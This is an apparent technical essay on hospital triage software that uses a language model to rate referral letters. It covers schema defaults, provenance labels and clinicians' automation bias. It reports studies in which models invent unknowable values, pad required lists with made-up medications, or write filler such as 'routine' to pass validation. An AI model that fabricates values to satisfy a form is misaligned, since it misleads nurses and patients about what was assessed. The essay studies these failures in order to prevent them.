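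A clear mark showing that the value is a default should lower *q*. If *q* fell to 0.1, the formula would give a limit of 12%, and "routine" would appear acceptable. However, the formula leaves out the time nurses spend reading the letter when they notice the mark. They would spend those six minutes nine times out of ten, which adds 5.4 minutes to the 5 minutes of expected loss. The total of 10.4 minutes is much better than the total for an unmarked default, but still worse than sending the letter straight to the nurse.

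When the formula includes this reading time, *q* cancels out. Filling in is better only if *p* × *L* is less than *h*. With these numbers, *p* must be below 1.2%, however clear the mark is. This assumes that a nurse who reads the letter always gets it right.

The same calculation can favour a default when little is at stake. Suppose the form also asks whether the patient prefers reminders by text message or by post, and the model leaves this blank. If "post" is wrong 30% of the time and a wrong choice wastes five minutes of staff time, the expected loss from filling in "post" is at most 1.5 minutes. A nurse would need six minutes to search the letter, so using the default saves time on average.

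## When the form makes the model invent the missing answer

Suppose the hospital deletes its fallback code, removes every default from the schema and the database, and makes every field required. An output without an urgency level now fails validation, so no software default can reach the nurse.

Letter 640 is a cover sheet with the patient's name and age and the words "please see attached letter", but the attachment did not scan. The model has nothing to base an urgency level on, yet the schema permits only "urgent", "semi-urgent" and "routine". If the model writes "routine", the output passes every check on the first attempt, and the nurse sees the same word that the fallback code used to insert. The ban has then replaced a software default with filler written by the model, which is harder to find.

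The schema for letter 640 has no escape value, which is an allowed answer for missing information, such as "insufficient evidence" or null. Adding one helps a lot with some models but hardly at all with others.

### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models 40 social media posts and asked how people were reacting. Each post came with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, so any description of the reaction was invented. The models answered in three formats: ordinary prose, a JSON form with an escape value in every field, and a JSON form with required fields and no escape values. The last form required a sentiment from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote.

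Usman defines two measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of outputs that give a concrete answer to an unanswerable field when the form has no escape values. The escape utilization rate is 100% minus the share of invented answers when the form has escape values. A model that invents an answer 9% of the time despite having escape values has an escape utilization rate of 91%.

| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with escape values | Invented without them |
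|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the form matters. It invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers but in all 40 answers on the form without escape values, where it reported "mixed" opinion and listed themes from replies it had never seen. The evidence is weaker for the nine open-weight models because they already invented reactions in at least 65% of their prose answers. For them, the form made an existing problem worse.

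Escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly worked for Opus 4.8, but the open-weight models mostly didn't use them. Gemma 4 26B had an escape rate of 40%, and none of the other eight exceeded 8%.

One possible explanation is that the smaller models could not produce the escape value reliably. To test this, Usman reran five of them with constrained decoding and made the escape value one of the permitted answers. In 40 trials per model, none used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two models used it 12 times in total for the level of controversy, typically after inventing the rest of the reaction. So they could produce the escape value, but they did not use it where it would have prevented an invention.

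Instructions did not reliably help either. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced how often they invented it in prose from 39% to 4%. On the form without escape values, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, although each model had only ten trials. A prompt that prevents invention when a programmer tests it in a chat window could therefore fail once the software adds the form.

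Whether a model invents values can also depend on how it is accessed. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a team reports that GPT-5.2 filled an invoice form with made-up values when the input was empty, even though the team had told it to leave the fields at their defaults. The problem appeared on OpenAI's test page, but the team could not reproduce it through the API. The hospital should therefore test the exact route its letters take.

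### Fixed choices and free text

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. On the form without escape values, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials. For example, it inferred a "frustrated" customer from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three trials but never invented a quote, writing in the quote field that none was available.

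The model can write such a disclaimer in a text field, but not when it must choose from a fixed list of options. On letter 640, the model might give "routine" as the urgency and "referral letter not attached" as the reason. A nurse who reads the reason would catch the problem, but the booking software uses only the urgency. The hospital can find some of this filler by searching its old records for ordinary urgency levels whose reasons mention missing information. The search would miss cases where the model also invented a reason.

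### Refusals that break the form

Haiku 4.5 has a coerced fabrication rate of 0% because it never filled in the form that lacked escape values. In all 40 trials, it instead explained in prose why it could not answer honestly. Opus 4.8 also refused to fill in the form in 39 of 53 trials.

None of the three Claude models invented anything on the support tickets, in any format. Sonnet 4.6 had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, but it refused to invent a customer's words in all 20 trials. When Usman supplied the transcript, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution. The change in Sonnet's behavior suggests that the hospital cannot rely on a result from another kind of document. Models also differ sharply from one another on related tasks. Li and colleagues found that in every call, two models filled in a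 parameter they could not know, while five others never did.

A refusal protects the patient only if the software preserves it. If Haiku 4.5 returns a prose explanation that letter 640 has no clinical content, the validator rejects it as invalid JSON, and the hospital's old fallback code would have recorded the letter as "routine".

On the tickets, Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON with fields of its own design: a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software can read this more easily than prose, but only if the programmer expects it. Otherwise the software may drop the unknown status field and fill the urgency field with a schema default.

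### Minimum counts

A programmer who wants more informative recommendations might use JSON Schema's "minItems" setting to require the model to list at least three findings from each letter. If a letter contains just one finding, the model can meet the minimum only by adding two entries that do not belong.

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested this on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and clinical case reports. They knew how many correct items each document contained, from zero to six, and asked eight open-weight models to list them. In one example, an email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. The model returned the request, another sentence from the email, and "Thanks, Alan".

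The table covers minimums of three and five. The first column of figures uses only documents with fewer correct items than the minimum.

| What the model received | Lists that were too long | Correct items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| A minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line saying fewer items are fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| A minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% | 8.6% |
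| The same, with "N/A" allowed as an entry | 51.0% | 13.6% |

The 34.5% in the first row reflects ordinary mistakes, since models often list too many items even without a minimum. To isolate the effect of the minimum, Barali and Paudel looked at the documents for which a model had listed the right number of items when given no count. An unenforced minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, while a stated maximum made only 5.0% too long. The minimum therefore caused most of the padding on those documents.

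Padding is hard to catch because much of it comes from the source document. A program can check that each entry appears there, but about half of the added entries passed this check, and "Thanks, Alan" would pass too. Other additions were invented. For a case report that mentioned three medications, one model met a minimum of five by adding a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "if applicable". Similar additions to a referral could mislead a nurse about what treatment the patient had received.

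Retrying after a failed check, as is usual, can make this much worse. When a list was shorter than the minimum, Barali and Paudel sent it back to the model once with the validation error. Among the returned lists, the share that were too long rose sharply for both models: Qwen3.5-9B went from 10.0% before the retry to 69.0% after it, and Kimi K3 went from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message only repeats the minimum, so a model that follows it has little alternative to padding the list. The same retry that fixes a code fence can therefore also turn a short, accurate list into a padded one.

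When Qwen3.5-9B was allowed to reason before answering, it returned lists that were too long 81–83% of the time, up from 43–47% without reasoning. In almost nine out of ten of these padded outputs, the reasoning text mentioned that the document had too few items.

Requiring even one item can lead models to invent an answer. On documents with no correct items, models listed at least one in 34.9% of outputs when no count was specified and in 82.4% with an enforced minimum of one. A minimum of one is also the minimum programmers are most likely to encounter. Of 9,542 real schemas that Barali and Paudel examined, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of texts or records, and 0.3% required two or more.

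Barali and Paudel registered their main tests in advance, which makes those results more convincing, but their retry and reasoning tests were exploratory. They tested only open-weight models, and commercial ones may pad less. GPT-5.5 invented entries for a list with a minimum length in only three of Usman's 20 ticket trials. Barali and Paudel also chose their documents to include many short lists, so their percentages do not show how often padding would occur in the hospital's letters.

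### Filler by instruction

Some prompts tell the model exactly what filler to write. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, tested how well models extract information from images into forms. Their prompt includes rules for a required field whose value the model cannot find. Unless the schema specifies a default or a limit that forces another value, the model should write:

| Type of field | Filler |
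|---|---|
| Text | # |
| Fixed choice | The first permitted option |
| Number | 0 |
| Yes/no | False |
| Date | 1 January 1970 |

"False" under "warning signs present" looks like a finding, and the first permitted option looks like a model judgment. Other placeholders are easier to spot, since no nurse would mistake "#" for a reason and a 1970 appointment date would look odd. The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values, apparently on the assumption that this is compatible with these rules.

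Predictable filler has some advantages over free invention. A benchmark needs one correct answer for each required field, and Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they created their reference answers. In the hospital, however, the rule for fixed choices would make a patient's recorded urgency depend on the order of a list. Letter 640 would be marked urgent if the schema listed "urgent" first, but routine if a programmer later sorted the options alphabetically.

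The hospital could make the same rule much safer by putting "insufficient information" first, because the model's filler would then be visible in the urgency field too.

### What constrained decoding prevents and costs

Constrained decoding enforces the schema more strictly and prevents some failures, but it cannot supply information that the letter lacks. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) measured its effects in *ExtractBench* by having six commercial models extract data from 35 PDF documents. They ran all 210 combinations twice, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output feature.

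With the schema in the prompt, 103 of the 210 outputs were invalid. In 31 cases the cause was an extra comma, which constrained decoding should prevent. Length limits still apply, so the researchers seem too optimistic in expecting constrained decoding to also prevent the nine failures in which the output broke off early.

Overall, constrained decoding reduced the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77. Most of the drop came from résumés. The models had produced 26 valid outputs for them with the schema in the prompt, but all three providers rejected the résumé schema when asked to enforce it. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the programmer gets an error instead of a plausible value.

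The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. On research papers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. These differences are weak evidence about constrained decoding in general because they come from only ten credit agreements and six research papers. Feng and colleagues compared six models on about 1,200 images, and all six matched more fields, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points, when they followed a prompt than when they used a structured output feature.

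These losses may come from the prompts, though. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open-weight models and found that apparent losses came largely from differences in prompts and output formats, not from blocking invalid text. Ferguson and colleagues moved the schema out of the prompt when they turned on enforcement, so the prompt and the enforcement changed together.

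Very small models may have a separate problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid form can leave no suitable place for them. The model can then give a wrong answer that still fits the schema. OpenAI's structured output feature generates fields in the order the schema lists them, so the hospital can reduce this risk by putting the reason field before the urgency field. The model would then describe the letter before choosing a category. None of these studies tested whether this field order reduces invention.

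Constrained decoding would prevent code fences and misspelled field names, and the hospital's form has only three fields, so a provider is unlikely to reject it as too complex. But constrained decoding would also stop a model like Haiku 4.5 from refusing in prose, so the hospital should add an escape value to the form before turning it on.

### Rules for the schema

**Every required fixed-choice field should have an escape value.** A simple program can search the schema for fields that lack one. According to OpenAI's guide, a required field can allow null as a value. But the guide's own example of such a field allows null as a type and leaves it out of the list of permitted options, so a validator following the ordinary rules of JSON Schema would reject null. The hospital should put the escape value in the list itself.

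A phrase such as "insufficient information" is safer than null for urgency, because a database or drop-down list may replace an empty value with "routine". The software should accept this phrase as a valid answer and send the letter to the nurse without a retry. It should keep the phrase separate from "not assessed", which the hospital displays when the model's output failed. A nurse who sees "insufficient information" should look for a missing page or call the family doctor, whereas a letter marked "not assessed" may be complete.

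**Lists should have no minimum length unless every document is certain to meet it.** If another program requires a minimum, the prompt should say that fewer items are fine, and the hospital should test whether this works. That instruction removed the effect on average in Barali and Paudel's main test, but four of the other models they tried still wrote longer lists than when no count was given. When a list is too short, the software should send it to the nurse instead of retrying with only the error message. A retry that says fewer items are acceptable might work better, but Barali and Paudel did not test this.

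The hospital should measure the escape rate of the model it uses. It can take 100 real letters, remove the clinical content, and count how often the model chooses "insufficient information" for the urgency. If the model does so every time, its true failure rate on such letters is probably below about 3%. Usman's result for GPT-5.5, no invented answers in 40 trials, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%.

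If ten letters a day arrive without clinical content, a model with Sonnet 4.6's escape rate of 10% would invent nine urgency levels a day, while one with Opus 4.8's rate of 91% would invent about one. These rates are for social media posts, so they only illustrate the possible range for referral letters.

The test also needs complete letters, because a model can use the escape value too often. If it marked 2% of the hospital's complete letters as insufficient, nurses would spend about two hours a day reading them. Barali and Paudel saw this kind of problem when they allowed "N/A" under an enforced minimum. The share of correct items that Ministral 3 14B missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. The hospital should count complete letters marked insufficient separately from invented answers, much as Ferguson and colleagues separate values the model failed to extract from those it made up.

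Letters with only some of the clinical content missing may be harder. A letter might mention a headache but not when it started, and reasonable nurses could disagree about whether that is enough to choose an urgency level. Usman's unanswerable items left out all the relevant evidence, so the results provide little evidence about such cases. The hospital could include some of these letters in its test and have two nurses independently decide which ones contain enough information.

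The published rates are also unreliable for newer models. Usman tested GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but OpenAI's guide already recommends GPT-5.6, and Verma's failure data include Sonnet 5. Model size does not predict the result either, since Haiku 4.5 refused the form, the larger Sonnet 4.6 usually filled it with invented answers, and Opus 4.8 mostly refused it. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the schema.

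If the escape rate is low, the hospital can choose another model or stop some letters before they reach the model. For example, the software could send any letter with fewer than 30 words straight to the nurse. This would catch the cover sheet in letter 640, but it would also send the nurse some short letters that the model could have assessed.

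## Recording where each value came from

At the hospital, the word "routine" can come from a model, from software that filled in a default, or from a nurse who corrected the record. If the database stores only the word, nobody can tell these cases apart later.

A provenance mark is a label that shows how a value got into a record. The code that inserts or changes the value can easily write the mark at the same moment, but keeping the mark is harder because every later program that copies, exports or summarizes the record can drop it.

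### How ordinary software loses the information

Some libraries already track part of what the hospital needs. Pydantic's *Models* describes model_fields_set, an attribute that lists the fields a program supplied when it created a record. The code below reads two outputs. The second has no urgency level, so the schema fills in the default.

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel

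class Triage(BaseModel):
    reason: str
    urgency: Literal["urgent", "semi-urgent", "routine"] = "routine"

a = Triage.model_validate_json('{"reason": "Knee pain", "urgency": "routine"}')
b = Triage.model_validate_json('{"reason": "Knee pain"}')

a.model_fields_set    # {'reason', 'urgency'}
b.model_fields_set    # {'reason'}

a.model_dump_json()   # {"reason":"Knee pain","urgency":"routine"}
b.model_dump_json()   # {"reason":"Knee pain","urgency":"routine"}
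```

The two lists differ, but the exported texts are identical, and usually only the text goes to the database. If another program then loads the second text with the same schema, Pydantic lists the urgency level as supplied because it appears in the text, even though it was originally a default.

The export setting "exclude_unset" leaves out any field that nobody supplied. This preserves the difference, but only until something else fills the gap, such as a database column with its own default. The setting "exclude_defaults" leaves out any field whose value equals the default, even if the model wrote it, as an example in Pydantic's *Serialization* shows. With that setting, the hospital would lose every "routine" the model chose.

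Pydantic's model_fields_set would not have helped with letter 412 either, because the fallback code builds a complete record and Pydantic lists all three fields as supplied. The attribute shows that some code passed in a value, not that a model wrote it. It also lists a field the same way whether or not Pydantic converted the value, so it can reveal schema defaults but not fallback defaults or repairs.

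When Pydantic's developers released version 2.12, they acknowledged that model_fields_set had proved difficult to use and added an experimental marker called MISSING. Pydantic leaves any field that holds this marker out of the export. If the hospital made MISSING the schema default for urgency, Pydantic would never fill in a real category when the urgency level was missing. The record would still not show why the level was missing.

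Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data between programs, uses the term "field presence" for whether a field has a value. Version 2 of the language tracked presence for single values, but version 3 at first dropped this for numbers, text and values chosen from a fixed list. Protocol Buffers' *Application Note* explains that, without tracking, a default value can mean that a program set the field to that value, that a program cleared the field, or that no program ever touched it. The default for a number is 0, so a confidence score of 0 could be a model's output or an empty field.

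The developers later let programmers turn tracking back on for individual fields, experimentally in release 3.12 and as a standard feature from 3.15. The newest form of the language tracks presence unless a programmer turns it off.

One program that doesn't track presence can erase the information for every other program. In an example from the note, program A tracks presence and sets a number to 0. Program B doesn't track it, and omits default values when it writes a message. If B reads A's message and sends it back without editing it, the field looks to A as if it was never set. The same exchange works correctly when the number is 1, so an auditor who tests only with unusual values, as in the broken-output test described earlier, would miss this fault. The test should also send a genuine "routine" and a genuine confidence of 0 through every program.

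When a field in this format has a fixed set of choices, one choice must be numbered 0, which makes it the default. Programmers usually name that choice "unknown". If the hospital gave 0 to "routine" instead, every unfilled urgency field would read as routine.

### How factories record doubtful readings

An operator in a control room has much the same problem as the nurse, because a temperature on the screen may be a live reading, an old one or a number somebody typed in. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, therefore sends a status code with each value. The OPC Foundation's *StatusCode assigned to a value* defines three grades, which are "good", "uncertain" when the value's quality is in doubt, and "bad" when nobody should use the value. Programs must check the grade before they use the value.

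More detailed codes give the reason for the grade. OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* includes these:

| Code | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No communication, last usable | Uncertain | The connection failed, and the value is the last good one |
| Last usable value | Uncertain | Whatever was updating the value has stopped |
| Substitute value | Uncertain | A person overwrote an operating value |
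| Initial value | Uncertain | The value is a starting value, set during configuration |
| Local override | Good | A person forced a value, usually after disconnecting the input |
| Sensor failure | Bad | The sensor behind the value failed |

The hospital should in particular copy OPC UA's rule that a value graded bad must be null. An older industrial code, "Bad_LastKnown", paired a bad grade with the last known reading. OPC UA does not allow this, so it grades such readings "uncertain" instead. Under this rule, letter 412 would have had a bad grade and an empty urgency field, so the nurse would have had no urgency value to mistake for advice.

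A grade alone would not be enough for the hospital, though. "Substitute value" and "local override" both describe numbers that a person entered, but the first is graded uncertain and the second good. An auditor who wants to know how often people overrule the system needs each value's origin as well as its grade.

### How health records explain a gap

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has codes for why a value is missing. HL7, which publishes FHIR, lists 15 of them in *DataAbsentReason*, and several fit the hospital's cases well.

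| Case | FHIR code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Letter 412: the answer broke off | error | A system or workflow error made the information unavailable |
| Letter 640: the model finds no clinical content | asked-unknown | The source was asked but does not know |
| The model refuses to answer | asked-declined | The source was asked but declined |
| The software sends a very short letter straight to the nurse | not-asked | The workflow did not lead to the value being known |

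With these codes, the software could pick out the letters marked "error" and run only those again.

HL7 is also drafting a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, to labeling data that AI helped to produce. The guide defines a tag, "Artificial Intelligence asserted", that software can attach to a whole record or one element of it. A linked provenance record can then list the model, the prompt, the patient data the model received and the person who checked the result.

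The tag covers any influence by any kind of AI, so it cannot distinguish a model judgment from a default. If the hospital attached it to everything its assistant returned, the default for letter 412 would be labeled as coming from AI, which would be more misleading than no label. The hospital would need to tag individual elements and add its own record of where each one came from.

### How statisticians flag filled-in figures

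Statistical offices often fill gaps in survey data, a practice known as imputation, and they flag the results. The *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) from SDMX, a standard for exchanging official statistics, uses "E" when the agency supplying a figure estimated it and "I" when the agency receiving the data filled a gap. Other codes cover data that cannot exist, data that exist but that nobody collected, and figures that nobody has validated.

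If the model is treated as the sender, "E" is like filler written by the model, and "I" is like a default inserted by software. But unlike a statistical office, which flags its own estimates, a model usually writes filler without a flag.

US census data have flags that record both what an editor did and why. For birth month in the 1950 census, the codes published by IPUMS, a project that distributes census data, include these:

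| Original answer | Logical edit | Hot deck |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 1 | 4 |
| Illegible | 2 | 5 |
| Missing | 3 | 6 |

A logical edit infers a missing answer from other information about the same person or household. IPUMS's *Introduction to data editing and allocation* gives the example of a child under twelve with no recorded marital status, whom the rules count as never married. A hot deck copies the answer of a similar respondent. Both methods use some information about the person, so the values they produce are better founded than a constant such as "routine", but the census still flags those values.

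Recording the reason separately would help the hospital too, since truncated answers and refusals need different fixes.

SDMX and OPC UA both allow a missing status to be read as normal or good, a weakness the hospital should avoid. If an SDMX figure has no status code, users may assume "A", for a normal value. An OPC UA server that does not support status information must return "good", and the compact binary form of an OPC Foundation message leaves out the status when it is good. These conventions save space and keep older systems working, but if a program drops the status, a doubtful value will look like a good one. SDMX's 2025 revision added a safer option, a code for "status unknown".

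### Six origins for the hospital's values

The hospital needs only a small vocabulary:

| Origin | Meaning |
|---|---|
| model | The usual model wrote the value, and software did not change it |
| repaired | Software changed the model's output so that it would pass, but kept its meaning |
| substitute model | A different model assessed the letter and wrote the value |
| default | A programmer chose the value in advance, and software inserted it |
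| absent | There is no value |
| human | A person entered or changed the value |

The escape value "insufficient information" has the origin "model", because the model wrote it after receiving the letter. A system that copies facts straight from its input, such as the patient's date of birth, would need a seventh origin, perhaps "source".

With these origins, the full record for letter 412 looks like this:

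```json
{
  "letter": 412,
  "urgency": {
    "value": null,
    "origin": "absent",
    "reason": "length limit reached on all 4 attempts",
    "original_text": "{\"urg",
    "validator_version": "2.3.1",
    "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:52Z"
  },
  "queue_priority": {
    "value": "urgent",
    "origin": "default",
    "reason": "urgency absent",
    "original_text": null,
    "validator_version": "2.3.1",
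    "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:52Z"
  }
}
```

The booking software sorts by "queue_priority", which holds a cautious default. The nurse's recommendation comes from "urgency", which is empty.

The original text lets an auditor check a repair. It may contain patient details, so it needs the same protection as the letter. If someone discovers a bug in the validator, the hospital can use the validator version to find every record that the faulty version produced. The time can show that 60 failures happened within one hour, which would suggest an outage at the model provider.

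Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a similar record in a system that summarizes shift logs for the next crew. In the first version, one prompt produced the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The next crew could not tell whether an empty list of events meant that the shift had no events or that the model had left them out.

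The engineers then had ordinary code copy facts such as times and severity levels from the log, and used the model only for questions that needed interpretation. If the model returned a different value for a copied fact, the software kept the log's value and recorded both. The new summaries also showed how each section was filled. When there was nothing to report, the software recorded what it had checked. The engineers used only 15 synthetic logs, so the test is better evidence that keeping such a record is practical than that crews use it well.

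### Rules for writing the mark

The code that creates or changes a value should record where the value came from, rather than leaving that to the model. If the schema sent to the model contained an "origin" field, the model would fill it in like any other field, and its answer would be no more reliable than the rest of the output.

**The origin field should have no default.** If it defaulted to "model", any code that forgot to write a mark would create a false model judgment. The database can enforce this and the null rule from OPC UA in three lines:

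```sql
urgency         text,
urgency_origin  text NOT NULL,
CHECK ((urgency IS NULL) = (urgency_origin = 'absent'))
```

The second line rejects a record without a mark. The third requires the urgency level to be blank if the origin is "absent" and filled in otherwise. Suppose a programmer later gives the urgency column the default "routine", and the software leaves that column out when it saves letter 412 as absent. The database would fill in "routine", which conflicts with the mark, and reject the record. The programmer would get an error, which is much better than a false recommendation, provided that the software handles the error and keeps the letter on the nurse's list.

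**Approval should not change the origin.** If a nurse approves a default and the software changes its origin to "human", the default will look like the nurse's own judgment in the records. The software should record the approval in a separate field, with the nurse's name and the time. It should change the origin to "human" only when the nurse enters a value, and it should keep the earlier entry so an auditor can see what the nurse replaced. The hospital can then calculate how often nurses agree with the model, using only the records where a model gave an answer.

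Records from before the change need a temporary seventh label, such as "unrecorded". Most of them probably contain model judgments, but the hospital can't tell which ones, so labeling them all "model" would hide the old defaults permanently.

The marks cannot show whether a value written by the model is filler. If the model writes "routine" for the cover sheet in letter 640, the software will correctly record that the model wrote it. The hospital's documentation should therefore define "model" as "written by the model", not "assessed by the model".

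### Passing the mark to another model

Suppose a second model summarizes the day's records for the head nurse. Its summary could leave out or soften the fact that letter 412 was not assessed.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, measured how a warning gets lost in this kind of handoff. They wrote 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeated an invented fact from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. They asked four models directly whether each claim was well sourced. Each model also summarized the pages and then answered a question from that summary alone. In another condition, the model received its summary with its own earlier label for the source. In the last condition, it received a briefing and a label from Claude Opus, which had labeled every weak source correctly.

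| Model | Weak sources it flagged | Called established, summary only | With its own label | With Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognized almost every weak source when asked, but it called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers written from its own summaries. Attaching its label reduced that number to 3.

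The form of the label mattered less than whether a model could rewrite it. With either a fixed English sentence or a JSON field, the four models accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. When the researchers told a model to explain the sourcing in its own words, the four models still accepted none of the weak claims but only 344 of the well-supported ones, because the explanations added unnecessary doubts. The hospital's software should therefore insert a fixed sentence, such as "Letter 412: not assessed, because the model's answer was cut off", rather than ask the second model to describe the problem.

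A wrong label is just as influential as a correct one. Jiao and colleagues also used a poor labeler that sometimes marked weak sources as independent. The models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. If the hospital mislabels a placeholder as "model", the summary will probably present it as a model's judgment.

The experiment is only a rough guide to the hospital's case. The labels described web sources rather than missing outputs, each handoff contained a single claim, and the four models are old. Newer models might preserve a warning better in their own summaries, but including a fixed sentence takes almost no effort.

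### Values calculated from other values

The hospital might calculate a priority score for each patient, with 10 points for an urgent letter, 5 for a semi-urgent one, 1 for a routine one and another point for each week of waiting. A patient who has waited three weeks and whose letter was marked "routine" by default gets a score of 4. The score doesn't show that one of those points came from fallback code.

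A calculated value should therefore inherit the weakest origin among its inputs. The hospital could rank origins from strongest to weakest: human, model, substitute model, repaired, default, absent. The order of the first four is debatable but matters little, because in each case a person or a model assessed the letter. The score of 4 would have the origin "default". If the urgency level were absent, the score would be absent too. The programmer has to write this rule explicitly, since many programs treat a blank as zero when they add numbers.

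The OPC Foundation's *WorstQuality* function in OPC UA works on the same principle. It returns the worst status among the readings in a period, so one bad reading among a thousand good ones gives "bad". The problem also occurs in official statistics. Fisher's *Assessing the Effect of Allocated Data on the Estimated Value* examines a US survey in which total household income includes imputed amounts that a reader of the total cannot see.

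The rule suits a score for one patient but not an average over many. If 2.5% of letters receive a default, as in the earlier estimate, about 92% of averages over 100 letters would include at least one default and so have the origin "default". People would soon ignore that label.

For averages, the OPC Foundation lets users set thresholds instead. An average is marked bad if the share of bad readings reaches one limit. If it doesn't, the average is marked good if the share of good readings reaches a second limit, and uncertain otherwise. For example, if 92 of 100 readings are good, 8 are bad, and the limit for "bad" is 20%, the average is marked good when the second limit is 90% but uncertain when it is 95%. A threshold can be useful for triggering an alarm, but the label alone doesn't show how many readings were bad.

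A count is more informative. Suppose the hospital's model also rates how complete each letter is, from 0 to 10, and the software enters a 5 when the rating is missing. Out of 100 letters, 92 have real ratings with a mean of 7.5, and 8 have the default:

(92 × 7.5 + 8 × 5) / 100 = (690 + 40) / 100 = 7.3

If the next 100 letters are of the same quality but no outputs fail, the mean will rise to 7.5. A manager could conclude that family doctors are writing better letters, when only the software has improved.

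The hospital should report "7.5, from 92 of 100 letters; 8 had no rating". If the model had rated those eight letters 0, the mean for all 100 would be 6.9, and if it had rated them 10, the mean would be 7.7. The hospital can publish this range when enough ratings are missing to matter. The US Census Bureau similarly publishes the rate of filled-in answers with the estimates from its American Community Survey.

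## How people respond to wrong or empty advice from a machine

A nurse who can't see the provenance mark stored in the database has to work out from the content alone that the "routine" on letter 412 is a placeholder.

Two lines of research study similar situations. One measures what people do when a machine's advice is wrong, and the other tests how people respond to reasons that look like explanations but contain no information. The experiments used advice written by a researcher or a model, rather than values that software inserted after a model failed, so applying their results to placeholders is an inference.

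### Wrong advice compared with good advice

Radiologists use a scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
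|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three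 of the six cases.

Averaged over all six cases, the physicians who received the planted errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, and their top diagnosis was right 18.3 points less often. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, their top diagnosis was right about 37 points less often in those cases. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

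Neither experiment included a group that worked without advice, so the reported differences combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large the harm is.

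### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The hospital could show the nurse no recommendation for letter 412, so it needs to know whether a wrong "routine" is worse than nothing.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an experiment that made this comparison. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis, published in July 2026, covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. On those 14, the typical reader detected 71% of the cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

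This is probably the closest of these experiments to letter 412, because the absence of a warning misled the readers. Eye tracking showed that the readers also searched slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and that each fixation was a little shorter. Those changes seem too small to explain the whole drop, so the readers may also have looked straight at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

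False alarms did much less damage. When the AI marked a suspicious area on a mammogram without cancer, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. Unlike a missing alarm, a false alarm gives the reader a particular place to check. By this reasoning, a default of "routine" is harder to catch than a default of "urgent". The pattern may not hold for everyone, though, since the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed suggestions that were too high.

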